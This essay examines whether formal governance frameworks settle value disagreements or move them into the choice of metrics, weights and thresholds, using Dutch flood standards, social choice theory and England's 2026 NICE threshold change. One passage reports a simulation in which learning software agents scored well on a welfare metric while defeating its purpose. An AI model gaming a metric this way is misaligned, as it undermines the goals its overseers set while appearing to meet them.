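# Does formalising a governance framework remove disagreement about values, or only move it into design choices?

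## What is a formal governance framework, and what would it take to remove a disagreement?

A governance framework is a set of rules that a state or organisation uses to decide what to permit, fund, build or forbid. Many consist of principles in ordinary language, such as "a project must be safe" or "its benefits must outweigh its harms". A formal framework specifies which quantities matter, how much each one counts and which limits no option may cross, so that anyone who starts from the same estimates reaches the same verdict. Regulators have long used numerical limits of this kind in aviation, nuclear power and flood protection, and researchers now propose them for artificial intelligence.

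People who disagree about whether something is "acceptably safe" may hope that a calculation will settle the matter. Critics answer that the calculation needs numbers for the things people value, so people will have the same disagreement about the numbers instead. Defenders reply that people can at least inspect numbers that are written down. Judging between these views requires knowing what a formal framework contains and what would count as removing a disagreement.

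### The schema and its four choices

Take a riverside city that has to choose a flood defence. It could raise its dikes a little, raise them a lot, build a storm barrier at the river mouth, or buy out the lowest streets and let them flood. Call any one of these options x. A simple formal framework picks among them like this:

$$\text{choose } x \text{ to maximise } \sum_i w_i\, m_i(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(x \text{ leads to an outcome in } C) \le \delta$$

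Each m_i(x) is a metric, a number representing how well option x does on one value. Expected deaths per year might represent safety, and the number of demolished houses might represent keeping neighbourhoods whole. The weight w_i sets how much one unit of that metric counts relative to one unit of another; deaths and costs have negative weights. The sign Σ means to multiply each metric by its weight and add the results. C is the set of outcomes the city treats as catastrophes, P is a probability, and δ (delta) is the highest probability of catastrophe the city will tolerate. The council rules out every option whose chance of catastrophe exceeds δ, scores the rest and chooses the one with the highest score.

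Before the formula can produce a result, someone has to choose the metrics, the weights, the contents of C and the value of δ. Values enter most directly through these four choices. Someone also has to estimate the probabilities and list the options, and a council cannot choose the buy-out if it never lists it.

The Netherlands runs a scheme of this type. Its Water Act caps the yearly probability of flooding for each segment of the main dikes. According to ENW, the Dutch network of flood-protection experts, the caps have two main sources. The first is a promise of equal minimum protection. Under the Delta Programme's *Delta Decision*, by 2050 nobody behind the dikes should face a yearly chance of death by flooding above 1 in 100,000. The second is a cost-benefit analysis to find the dike that minimises the sum of building costs and expected damage. The stricter result forms the basis of the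 cap.

All four choices are visible here. Building costs, damage and deaths are metrics. The analysis prices a death at €6.7 million, which is a weight because it determines how much dike-building one life can justify. C is "flooding", which the Act defines as a loss of flood defence capacity that leads to fatalities or substantial economic damage. In practice, engineers do not count a neighbourhood as flooded if the water there stays below 0.2 metres on average. The cap for each segment is a δ. ENW describes these standards as the result of a political process that drew on the calculations.

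Reasonable people can contest any of the four. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a teaching text, shows how the choice of metric can change a judgement about risk. In its example, a car has a technical fault that kills one user in 100,000 a year. With 1,000 such cars on the road, the fault kills about one person a century, and with 10 million it kills 100 people a year. The risk to each driver is the same, so a regulator who measures individual risk would treat the two cases alike, while one who counts total deaths would consider the second much worse.

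As for δ, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) finds that anyone who sets an acceptable level of risk has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of precautions should count, and choose how to handle uncertainty about all of these. It treats these as normative trade-offs, which depend on what is good or permissible. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) sets up gates that an AI system must pass before release, but states that it cannot prescribe universal values for the thresholds and that a company could set them loosely enough to block nothing.

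### Other ways to combine values

Adding up weighted metrics is one form of scalarisation, which combines several values into a single number so that all options can be ranked together. Outside the constraint, a large enough gain on one metric can then offset any loss on another, so enough money saved will make up for any number of deaths. Many people find this hard to accept. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, make the same complaint about the training of AI models, where developers often compress helpfulness and safety into one reward, so a high score on one can mask a severe violation of the other.

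The units of measurement also pose a problem. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) examines a measure of social loss with eleven components, including unmet need, corruption and administrative cost. Giving the components equal weights would not be a neutral starting point, because a component that ranges from 0 to 1 will affect the total far more than one that barely moves.

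One alternative gives a single value absolute priority. The city ranks its options by expected deaths and uses cost only to break ties. Decision theorists call such a rule lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025) recommends a lexicographic rule instead of its own points system where a catastrophe is possible and no benefit could compensate for it. Taken literally, the rule ranks a plan that saves one extra life in a thousand years above every cheaper plan, however large the difference in cost.

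A hard constraint only sorts options into those that pass and those that fail, with no extra credit for passing by a wide margin. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) follows the schema above almost exactly, with a weighted sum of benefits minus harms, subject to law, rights, safety and other limits. An option that breaks one of these limits is infeasible, however large its benefits.

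People can disagree about whether a concern belongs in the sum or in the constraint. Jansson, Botta and Richter (2026), in *Optimization under uncertainty*, note that climate modellers often turn planetary boundaries, the limits of a safe state for the earth system, into extra objectives that other objectives can outweigh. This choice can change the outcome. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes a welfare score for economies that automate, and reports a simulation in which learning software agents scored well with heavy automation and little redistribution, which defeated the score's purpose. Kandasamy concludes that the score needs a separate minimum for redistribution. This is one simulation by one independent researcher, but it shows how a constraint can protect something that a metric fails to protect.

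The city can also report the Pareto set without choosing one option from it. An option is in this set if no other option does better on one value without doing worse on another. If the barrier costs more than high dikes and saves fewer lives, the city drops it, and nobody who cares only about cost and lives has reason to object. The council still has to choose among the remaining options, and every choice involves a trade-off between values. Jansson and colleagues recommend reporting the Pareto set for many problems with several objectives, because a single "cost" figure hides the difficulty of setting the prices behind it.

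A weighted sum cannot select every option in the Pareto set. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on safety and thrift. The compromise belongs to the set because neither of the other plans scores at least as well on both values. But if the two weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4 and one of the extremes always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights will select the compromise. Bao and colleagues cite the general result that linear weights find only the options on the outer hull of what is achievable.

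The form of the rule matters even before anyone argues about numbers. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, show this with a moderation system that must remove or keep the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a famous image of the horrors of war that shows a naked child. Removing it gets a plus for protecting children and a minus for suppressing a historical document. Keeping it gets a minus for the first factor, a plus for the second, and another plus because the photograph is in the public domain. Different rules give different results from these same facts and marks. If the option with more pluses wins, keeping the photograph wins by two to one. If each option is scored only by the factor that seems most decisive for it, the two can tie. If an option needs two pluses to be permissible, only keeping the photograph is permissible. If any minus rules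 an option out, neither is permissible.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Residents of the city may disagree about how high a storm surge will rise or how many people would drown. These are factual disagreements, which better measurement can in principle settle. Residents may also disagree about how much the city ought to spend to save a life, or whether it may leave one district less safe than another. These are normative disagreements, about what is good, right or permissible, and they can remain even when everyone agrees on the measurements. Baum and Slavkovik similarly distinguish descriptive uncertainty, which comes from incomplete information about the world, from moral uncertainty, where people lack an agreed principle for the decision.

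In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), the mathematician David van Dantzig had to separate factual uncertainty from a value judgement. A flood had killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, and the government's commission wanted to know how high to build the dikes. His model balanced the cost of raising them against the expected losses from future floods. Some of its constants were uncertain, but he expected geologists to learn more about how fast the land was sinking, and oceanographers about how often very high tides occur. He wrote that no mathematics, statistics or economics could fix the factor that stood for human lives, and that the responsible authorities would have to decide it.

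He had more trouble with the interest rate, which his model used to convert future losses into present money. He found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the rate at a haphazardly chosen moment. The formula uses the same symbol for today's market rate, which is a fact, and for how far that rate should govern the protection of people not yet born, which is a normative question.

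A third kind of disagreement is about how to use a word. Two engineers may agree that ten centimetres of water stood in a street and still disagree about whether the street "flooded". Further measurement would not settle this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the many rival definitions of artificial general intelligence are not empirical hypotheses, so no result can refute them. Nobody can test whether a system is "better than a human" until someone specifies which human and which task.

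A useful test is to describe the situation without the word. If the engineers then have nothing left to argue about, their dispute was verbal. If they still argue about whether the city owes the residents compensation, the word was standing in for a normative question. Words in a formal framework easily come to stand in for such questions because their definitions affect the verdict. "Catastrophe" is the clearest example. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) has to set both a baseline and a degree of loss before the word applies to anything.

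### Four things formalising can do to a dispute

Suppose the city's residents disagreed about the dikes before anyone wrote down a formula. Formalising might end their dispute, narrow it, move it unchanged into the formula, or conceal it. To tell which happened, an observer needs a record of who wanted what, and why, before and after formalising.

The city can't show that the dispute has ended just by building something. Dutch law, for example, keeps flood standards in force even when someone revises one of the figures behind them, and the government reviews the standards every twelve years. This settles the decision for a while, but it doesn't show that anyone has changed their mind. Better evidence would be that former opponents accept the metrics, weights and limits as well as the verdict, and still accept them in the next case, when the formula gives a result they don't want. Disputes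 about facts or words can plausibly end this way once the parties share the data or fix a definition, but normative disputes are much harder to end.

Narrowing leaves some disagreement in place but reduces its effect on the decision. The observer can check for it by running the calculation with each party's own weights and comparing the results. In van Dantzig's model, the best dike height depends on the logarithm of the value at risk, so large differences in value become small differences in height. He tried doubling the material losses to allow for human lives, an allowance he thought went far beyond any acceptable sum per life. On his cautious figures, this adds about 27 centimetres to the best height. Two people whose loss estimates differ by that factor still disagree about what a life is worth, but the heights they recommend differ only by that amount. Narrowing has also occurred if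 everyone agrees to rule out options outside the Pareto set, or if the parties can identify the one number they still disagree about.

If the dispute has only moved, the same people are on the same sides but argue over different things. Those who wanted high dikes now want a heavier weight on lives or a smaller δ, and those who wanted low dikes want the reverse. An observer could predict each side's position on the number from its earlier position on the dike, and the verdicts are as far apart as before. The dispute may still be easier to follow. *A framework for auditing grounding claims* (2025), which deals with claims that an AI system's words connect to what they are about, holds that stating one's choice of target and metric makes disagreement about them open to inspection. It adds that the acceptance thresholds still need their own justification.

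Concealment is harder to detect, because the people who would object may not know there is anything to object to. It has occurred if changing some parameter within the range that informed people defend reverses the verdict, and if those who live with the verdict either cannot find out who set that parameter or take it for a technical detail. The parameter may not be written down, because a procedure can trade one value against another without stating the rate. Baum and Slavkovik suspect something like this happens when AI developers collect people's preferences in place of moral argument, which they think relocates the moral choices, often opaquely. Van Dantzig saw it in his own work. He left the factor for human lives to the authorities, but conceded that even the "best estimates" of the other constants were rather arbitrary, so that part of the decision already "hides itself behind the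 selection of these constants".

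## Why might formalising a framework only move the disagreement?

Critics of formal frameworks usually have no quarrel with the arithmetic. Their argument, the relocation objection, runs as follows:

1. A formal framework gives no verdict until someone has fixed its metrics, weights, threshold and catastrophe definition, and the rule that combines them.
2. Reasonable people defend different settings, and different settings give different verdicts.
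3. Facts and logic alone do not show which settings are right. Choosing them takes a judgement about what is good, right or permissible.
4. People who disagreed about the verdict because of their values will disagree about the settings for the same reason.
5. So formalising leaves the normative disagreement in place and moves it into the design choices.

Premise 1 follows from the schema, and anyone can check premise 2 by changing a setting and recalculating the result. Premise 3 is harder to assess because there are several apparent ways around it. The riverside city could try to derive the right settings from the facts, ask its residents what they want, or look for a procedure that everyone accepts as fair. The objection takes a different form against each attempt. Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but the conclusion depends on it.

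### One changed setting, a different winner

Suppose the city has four flood plans to choose from. The figures are imaginary. Benefit is the average damage a plan avoids per household, in thousands of euros. Fairness is a score out of ten for how evenly the plan protects the districts. The last two columns give the chance of a catastrophe over the plan's lifetime, under a narrow and a wide definition. The narrow definition counts only floods that kill more than a hundred people. The wide definition also counts floods that leave a district uninhabitable for a year.

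| Plan | Benefit | Fairness | Catastrophe, narrow | Catastrophe, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 0.8% | 3% |
| B | 6 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| C | 4 | 8 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| D | 5 | 6 | 0.6% | 1.5% |

The council begins with a weight of 0.7 on benefit and 0.3 on fairness. It tolerates a 1% chance of catastrophe (δ) and uses the narrow definition. All four plans pass, and plan A wins with a score of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2. The next table shows the scores when the council changes one setting and leaves the rest alone.

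| Setting | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.2 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 | A |
| Equal weights | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | B |
| δ = 0.5% | fails | 6.3 | 5.2 | fails | B |
| Wide definition | fails | 6.3 | 5.2 | fails | B |
| Median benefit | 4.4 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 | B |

Each change on its own makes B the winner, although nobody has learned anything new about the river. In the last row, the council uses the median household's benefit instead of the average. Plan A protects a few expensive riverfront streets extremely well, which raises the average, but the median household avoids only 5,000 euros of damage. The average and median are the same for each of the other three plans.

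A resident who wants plan B can therefore make any of four requests. Asking for fairness to count for more is openly political, while asking for the median sounds like a statistician's advice, though here it has the same effect. Settings also interact. The wide definition and the 0.5% limit each select B on their own, but if the council adopts both, B fails too and only plan C remains.

### Facts alone do not fix the settings

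The city cannot work out which row of the table is correct from facts alone. The philosopher David Hume observed in 1739 that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Engineers can establish that plan A carries a 0.8% chance of catastrophe. To conclude that the city should reject plan A, the council also needs a premise such as "no plan may carry more than 0.5%", which it cannot get by measuring the river.

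People who design formal frameworks often accept that formalising does not settle disagreement about values. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems against a tolerated failure rate, which it also calls δ. The paper deliberately makes the method unusable until a public process has decided what failure rate society accepts. It compares δ to the safety level in IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard. Engineers assign that level before they design a system because it determines what evidence they will need. On this account, certification cannot end the moral debate, because it begins only after the debate is over.

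*A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction* (2026) takes the same position about a formal logic for deciding when a hypothesis is plausible enough to act on. The user commits to a hypothesis once its support crosses a threshold, τ (tau), provided that no strong rival comes close. The threshold marks where those in charge consider acting less risky than waiting, a judgment that the paper says is "supplied to the logic" and "not derived by it". Definitions can play the same role. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, hidden parameters in most definitions of artificial general intelligence largely determine the verdict.

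Watching what residents do may not show the city what they value, because the same choice can have different causes. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) examines this problem in AI systems that learn values from records of human choices. A choice may express a deep commitment, or it may come from a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or a wish to influence the system, and the record looks identical in every case. A household that stays in a flood-prone street may have accepted the risk, may not know about it, or may be unable to afford to move.

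A more careful analyst could grant that values have to come from somewhere, assume a general form for them, and use data only to fill in the numbers. Some AI researchers do this with "assistance games", in which a machine assumes that a person has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and tries to estimate it. Spizzirri replies that this moves the gap between facts and values, because the assumption about form is already a normative commitment. The city would face this problem if it fitted weights to a survey. A resident who believes that the city may never trade a district's safety for money would show up in the results as someone with a very large weight on fairness, which wrongly implies that she would accept the trade for enough money.

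Moral realists, who hold that there are objective moral facts, could answer that the right weights exist and we need to discover them. Spizzirri allows for this but points out that realists disagree sharply about what the moral facts are, and that nobody has a method for checking whether an estimate of them is correct.

Hume's gap shows that some value judgement has to enter the framework, but it does not show that anyone will dispute that judgement. For example, "Fewer drownings are better than more" is a normative premise that nobody in the city is likely to oppose.

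### Leaving the weights out

The council could avoid setting weights by asking only for the Pareto set, which on benefit and fairness contains A, B and C. Spizzirri considers this a real improvement on a single score because it doesn't force every pair of options into a ranking. But he argues that it only defers the choice, which someone then makes by applying unstated weights, breaking the tie arbitrarily, or asking a human to judge the case.

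The unstated weights are easy to recover in the example. If the council picks A over B, it gives up four points of fairness for 3,000 euros per household. In a weighted sum, that exchange only makes sense if benefit has a weight above 4/7, or about 0.57. The council has acted as if it held such a weight without ever announcing it, which is an example of hidden scalarisation.

Deferring the choice matters more when someone has to choose often. Spizzirri has in mind an AI system that acts constantly, so asking a person every time would be unworkable. A city chooses a flood plan once in a generation, so it is practical for the council to settle the choice by voting on three plans. By then, one plan has already been ruled out because it is outside the Pareto set. Residents can also vote out the council members who make the decision.

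Returning to principles in ordinary language would not avoid the problem. Spizzirri discusses Constitutional AI, a method for training a model to follow written principles. He argues that an instruction to be helpful and harmless states the conflict between the two values without resolving it. The model still learns some ranking of them in training, which its designers may find harder to inspect than a written weight. Because his argument also counts against informal frameworks, it gives a city no reason to prefer them.

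### Asking people what they want

Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, might let the people affected supply the values if experts cannot. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes it as a way to add up individual views fairly without first finding principles that everyone shares. According to the paper, however, such processes seem unable to settle deeper questions about whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

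*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) sets out three questions in detail: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Different answers produce different results, so there is no single "view of society" to collect. Designers cannot leave these questions to the process itself, because someone has to set up the process first. Baum gives the example of women's suffrage. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

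Kevin Baum and Slavkovik use the same three questions to argue that collecting preferences only relocates the moral choices. The verdict on the "Napalm Girl" photograph depended on the platform's rule for combining moral considerations. Suppose the platform drops such rules and asks people instead. It first has to decide whom to ask, such as its users, the wider public or Phan Thi Kim Phúc, the girl in the photograph, who is still alive. It then has to choose between counting complaints, running a survey and convening a discussion. A user who would report the picture at a glance might defend it after an hour's talk about the war. Finally, it has to combine the answers. Under a majority vote, Phan Thi Kim Phúc would be one voter among millions, but the platform could instead leave the matter to her by giving her a veto.

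Baum and Slavkovik think there are good reasons for some vetoes. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who proposed that individuals should have the final say over certain decisions, whatever the majority wants. Sen also showed that no rule can guarantee this along with other attractive properties. For example, a person who thinks nudity is wrong may want her own phone to block nude pictures, and a phone that followed the average view of all users would override her.

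People not yet born are the voters most likely to be missing from a decision on a flood plan. Seth Baum notes that future generations could vastly outnumber the present one, and that a process that consults only living people will probably give them little consideration. Children raise a similar problem, since about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. LaCroix (2026) makes the related point in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that an AI system can perform almost perfectly and be fully transparent, yet still serve one group to the detriment of others. He concludes that technical design alone cannot settle whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what sacrifices.

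Some AI researchers aim for models that represent people's disagreement instead of merging their views. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) survey this work in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* and find that it has several distinct goals. If asked whether a city should expand car-free streets, a model could present the range of defensible views, argue from whichever perspective the user requests, or give each answer as often as the population does. Developers have to choose among these goals and decide whose preferences define success. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate why the second choice matters with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer an option. A model that swaps the two figures gets both groups badly wrong, but its overall average is still correct at 50%.

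Even a city that has settled standing and measurement will have trouble with aggregation. Suppose three residents rank raised dikes, a storm barrier and a buy-out of the lowest streets from best to worst. The first ranks them dikes, barrier, buy-out; the second, barrier, buy-out, dikes; and the third, buy-out, dikes, barrier. Majority voting then produces a cycle, because two of the three prefer dikes to the barrier, two prefer the barrier to the buy-out, and two prefer the buy-out to dikes.

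The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is more than a quirk of majority voting. Take any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. No such rule can meet three modest demands at once:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
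- No single person's ranking always prevails.

A city can escape Arrow's theorem by dropping one of its conditions. It could ask residents for scores on a common scale instead of rankings, but then it has to assume that one resident's seven means the same as another's. Some voting rules may still be better than others, but whoever picks one has to decide which attractive property to give up, and people who care about different properties can disagree about that.

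### Agreeing on a procedure

Residents who can't agree on a plan may still agree on how to decide. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron builds much of *Law and Disagreement* (1999) on this idea. He argues that because citizens disagree in good faith about justice and rights, they should settle such questions by majority decision, in a process that treats them as equals, rather than leaving the questions to judges. But he also holds that people disagree about procedures. They cannot choose a procedure by its results, because they disagree about which results are good, or by a procedural standard, because those standards are also in dispute.

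The philosopher Thomas Christiano objected that this leads to a regress. If every dispute needs a higher procedure to resolve it, and people dispute that procedure too, the disputes will never end. Waldron (2006), in *Disagreement and Response*, answers that Christiano has not shown the regress to be vicious. A regress is vicious only if nothing gets settled until every step is complete, and legislatures pass laws without first resolving the philosophical disputes about voting.

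Waldron also considers a sharper version of the challenge, that people who have to take a stand on a disputed procedure anyway could simply take a stand on the original question. He replies that a society needs some procedure whether or not people agree about it, and that designing one raises considerations such as fairness, voice and participation, which matter because people disagree and would not otherwise come up. If he is right, moving a dispute from dikes to voting rules also changes it, because the parties now have different reasons to weigh.

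However, it is hard to keep values out of the procedure. Eisgruber (2012) recounts in *Democracy and Disagreement* that Waldron rejects the proposal to count a procedure as respectful only if it also leads to substantively respectful outcomes. People disagree about which outcomes are respectful, so in Waldron's view this test would "privilege one controversial view about what respect entails". The same objection can be made to a formal framework that includes a right among its constraints.

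Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, argues that Waldron cannot be neutral. Waldron appears to hold that fair majority decisions bind everyone, that people can reasonably disagree about every principle of fairness and legitimacy, and that political power is legitimate only if its basis is beyond reasonable objection. Together, these claims imply that no government is legitimate, including one that follows majority rule. To avoid this conclusion, Estlund limits the disagreement: some objections must count as unreasonable even though the people who raise them are neither mad nor malicious. He also notes that a coin toss is as fair to everyone as a vote, yet nobody would want to make laws that way. Supporters of majority rule must therefore value something besides fairness, and others could dispute that value.

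Philosophers meet a similar regress when they ask what a person should do if she is unsure which moral theory is true. She could follow the theory she finds most probable, or she could score each act under every theory, weight the scores by her confidence in each theory, and choose the act with the highest average. If she is unsure which rule to follow, she seems to need a further rule for choosing between them, and so on. Tarsney (2019) argues that she can escape the regress if at least one norm applies to her whatever she believes about it, and that this norm need not be an ordinary moral theory. Spizzirri sees no such escape for designers who write down "meta-preferences", meaning preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values. Because people's meta-preferences also conflict, the designers either make an arbitrary choice at some level or never finish.

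The regress argument shows that no stopping point is neutral, but people may object less strongly to some stopping points than they did to the original plans. For example, residents who are bitterly divided over the dikes may be only mildly divided over whether the council should vote on them.

### How much of the disagreement survives

The arguments about inputs, aggregation and procedure all support premise 3, and they give good reason to think that formalising does not by itself remove a normative disagreement. The relocation objection often makes the stronger claim that the whole disagreement reappears inside the framework with its original force. That claim also requires premise 4, and it requires every difference in settings to produce a difference in verdict. The four flood plans show why a disagreement that is not removed may still be reduced.

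Plan B beats plan D on benefit, on fairness and on the chance of catastrophe under both definitions, so no positive weights can make D score higher, and no threshold can exclude B while admitting D. A resident who favoured D before seeing the table can no longer defend it by asking for a different weight, threshold or definition. This changes the dispute, because she now has to name a value that the table leaves out, challenge the estimates, or give up D.

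The weights also leave more room for agreement than the first comparison suggests. Suppose every plan is admissible, and call the weight on benefit w, so that fairness gets 1 − w. The scores of the three remaining plans are then:

$$A = 3 + 6w, \qquad B = 7 - w, \qquad C = 8 - 4w$$

Plan B beats C when w is above 1/3, and it beats A when w is below 4/7. Suppose one resident's weight is 0.35 and another's is 0.55. Relative to fairness, the second resident counts benefit more than twice as heavily as the first. That is a serious difference of values, but both residents prefer plan B, though they may disagree about the next decision.

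Agreement on one setting can also stop a disagreement about another from affecting which plan is chosen. If the residents accept the 0.5% limit on the narrow definition, plan A is ruled out, and B wins for every weight above 1/3. Residents with weights of 0.4 and 0.9, who would otherwise have backed different plans, now both back B.

A shared framework can also reduce the problem Arrow identified. Suppose the residents accept the scores and differ only about w. As w rises, any two plans switch order at most once. With an odd number of residents, the majority's ranking is therefore the ranking of the resident with the middle weight, and majority voting cannot produce a cycle. Arrow's theorem still holds, but it applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, and a shared framework can exclude the combinations that cause cycles. However, the residents must first accept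 the metrics and the weighted sum, which is hard for someone who thinks some trades are forbidden.

In *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, Dietrich proposes a rule that uses this kind of overlap even when people disagree about the whole procedure. The rule selects the option that the largest number of people's preferred procedures would select. Suppose five councillors each insist on a different row of the settings table. Four of those rows lead to B and one to A, so the rule selects B, although no two councillors agree on the settings. A councillor could reject Dietrich's rule and restart the regress, but the four who get the plan they wanted have little reason to.

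*The Last Vote* (2025) proposes a framework for governing language models. The framework looks for such overlap by recalculating its risk scores with alternative weights, to find out whether a disagreement is "fundamental or marginal". If the conflict is irreconcilable, it adopts the most protective assessment from the communities directly affected. That rule is a value judgement about who should prevail, and a group that wanted a less cautious policy could object to it.

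The relocation objection fully applies to some residents. When all the plans are admissible, someone with a weight of 0.2 wants plan C and someone with a weight of 0.7 wants plan A, and writing down their weights does not bring them closer to agreement. Formalising can even start a quarrel between two councillors who were content to agree that "the plan must be safe", if they discover that one meant 1% and the other 0.5%.

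Spizzirri is pessimistic about fixed values but does not oppose writing values down. He argues that every system of governance works through specifications, and that a specification becomes a trap when it stops changing in response to the process it governs. On this view, a weight that residents can revise after the next flood differs from one that nobody may change, even if both start at 0.7. How much disagreement survives in a particular case depends on the weights and limits people hold and the options they face. Hume, Arrow and Waldron give reasons to expect some disagreement to survive, but no way to tell how much.

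## Who sets a threshold, and on what grounds?

A council that wants a yes-or-no decision has to set a threshold, and any threshold can give opposite verdicts to plans that barely differ. When the riverside city capped the chance of catastrophe at 0.5%, plan B passed at 0.4% and plan D failed at 0.6%. Under the same cap, a plan at 0.49% would pass and one at 0.51% would fail, although no resident could notice the difference.

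England's health service has long used a threshold of this kind to decide which new medicines are worth their price. Ministers changed it in 2026, and the dispute that followed shows the grounds on which people defend a threshold.

### The price of a year in good health

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) in England should fund. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in a state half as good as full health counts as 0.5. A treatment can add QALYs by lengthening life, improving it, or both.

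NICE calculates the price of one additional QALY by dividing a new treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings, compared with existing treatment. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that, for most of NICE's history, a medicine had to cost less than £20,000 per additional QALY for routine use. Between £20,000 and £30,000, NICE also considered factors such as how uncertain the evidence was and how innovative the medicine was. Above £30,000, it did not consider the medicine cost-effective.

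In *We need to talk about values*, Charlton, DiStefano and colleagues (2023) imagine a drug for a form of motor neurone disease that gives each patient about 0.15 QALYs more than existing treatments. At a threshold of £30,000 per QALY, the NHS could pay up to £4,500 more per patient for the new drug. At £35,000, it could pay up to £5,250 more. A higher threshold can therefore raise the price of the same drug, as well as admit more medicines.

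### Ministers take over the threshold

On 1 December 2025, NICE announced that its cost-effectiveness threshold range would rise to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. This was the first formal increase since NICE was established in 1999, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. The increase was part of a wider agreement on medicines with the United States. In return, British drug exports worth at least £5 billion a year will enter the United States tariff-free for at least three years, according to the UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes to medicines* (2026).

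Ministers had no legal power to set the threshold when they made this agreement, as one of them acknowledged in a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026). The government therefore laid an amendment to the regulations that govern NICE before Parliament on 3 March 2026, to take effect on 24 March, and NICE's methods changed on 31 March. Ministers can now set the threshold for medicines, and NICE no longer has to consult anyone about changes that follow from their instructions.

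The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) defends the new power by calling the threshold "a matter of public policy". The threshold reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments, which the government thinks elected politicians should decide. NICE keeps control of its other methods. Its chief executive, Jonathan Benger, accepted this division when the new range took effect, and agreed that in a tax-funded service the government should decide how much to spend on medicines.

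Several people who responded to the government's consultation also wanted ministers to control NICE's discount rate, which sets how much future health counts relative to present health. Van Dantzig was troubled by the same kind of number in his dike model. The government left the discount rate to NICE as a matter of method, but people who care about preventing future illness have as much reason to argue about it as about the threshold.

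Of the 203 responses to the consultation, 76% opposed dropping NICE's duty to consult. Opinion on the ministers' power depended heavily on who was answering. When the government asked whether the power should cover all NICE guidance on health spending, 50 of the 76 organisations agreed, but 54 of the 80 professionals and 36 of the 47 people giving personal views disagreed. Many opponents feared political interference. People now disagreed about who should decide what a QALY is worth, as well as about its value. The government went ahead with its proposals unchanged. Its impact assessment did not estimate costs or benefits, because the power would have no effect until it was used to instruct NICE.

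Two campaign groups, Just Treatment and Global Justice Now, consider the legislation unlawful and undemocratic. Pharmacy Business reported that their lawyers wrote to the health department, threatening to seek judicial review unless the government revoked the legislation. In May, Global Justice Now's director announced in *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare* (Dearden, 2026) that the campaigners were taking the government to court.

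### What the money would buy elsewhere

Money that the NHS spends on a new medicine is money it can't spend on nurses, scans or hip operations. In 2015 the health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated what the NHS gives up. They compared local differences in health spending with differences in death rates, and concluded that the service gained one QALY for about every £12,936 of extra spending. If that is right, paying £30,000 to gain one QALY costs other patients

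$$\frac{30{,}000}{12{,}936} \approx 2.3 \text{ QALYs}$$

provided that the money comes out of existing services. The NHS as a whole is then worse off by about 1.3 QALYs. The same sum for other prices gives:

| Price the NHS pays for one QALY | QALYs lost elsewhere |
|---|---|
| £20,000 | 1.5 |
| £25,000 | 1.9 |
| £30,000 | 2.3 |
| £35,000 | 2.7 |
| £300,000 | 23 |

The last row is a real case. NICE uses a separate threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 for medicines that treat ultra-rare diseases, because companies find it hard to develop and test drugs for so few patients.

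The £12,936 is an uncertain estimate based on spending in 2008, and prices and services have changed since. *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25% is the wrong decision* (Edwards, 2026) provides a rough check. Edwards, a health economist, cites York research which found that £3 billion spent on prevention could produce 618,000 QALYs, around three times as many as the same money spent on treatment. That puts treatment at roughly £14,600 per QALY, close to Claxton's figure. Both figures come from York, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from different universities.

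How much health other patients lose, and which patients lose it, are factual questions. Better data could raise or lower the £12,936 estimate. The answer also depends on whether the Treasury pays for the medicines with new money. If it does, the loss falls on taxpayers or on schools and roads, and the NHS figure no longer measures it.

Whether some people's gains should count for more than others' is a normative question. One of the first medicines that NICE approved under the new range treats brain cancer in patients as young as 12. Someone could accept every number in the table and still think that a year of life for such a patient matters more than 2.7 QALYs spread over thousands of people with back problems. Someone else could consider that unfair to the people with back problems. The minimum strength of such a preference can be calculated from the table. Anyone who accepts Claxton's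 estimate and defends a £30,000 price on health grounds alone must count the recipient's QALY at least 2.3 times as heavily as each QALY lost.

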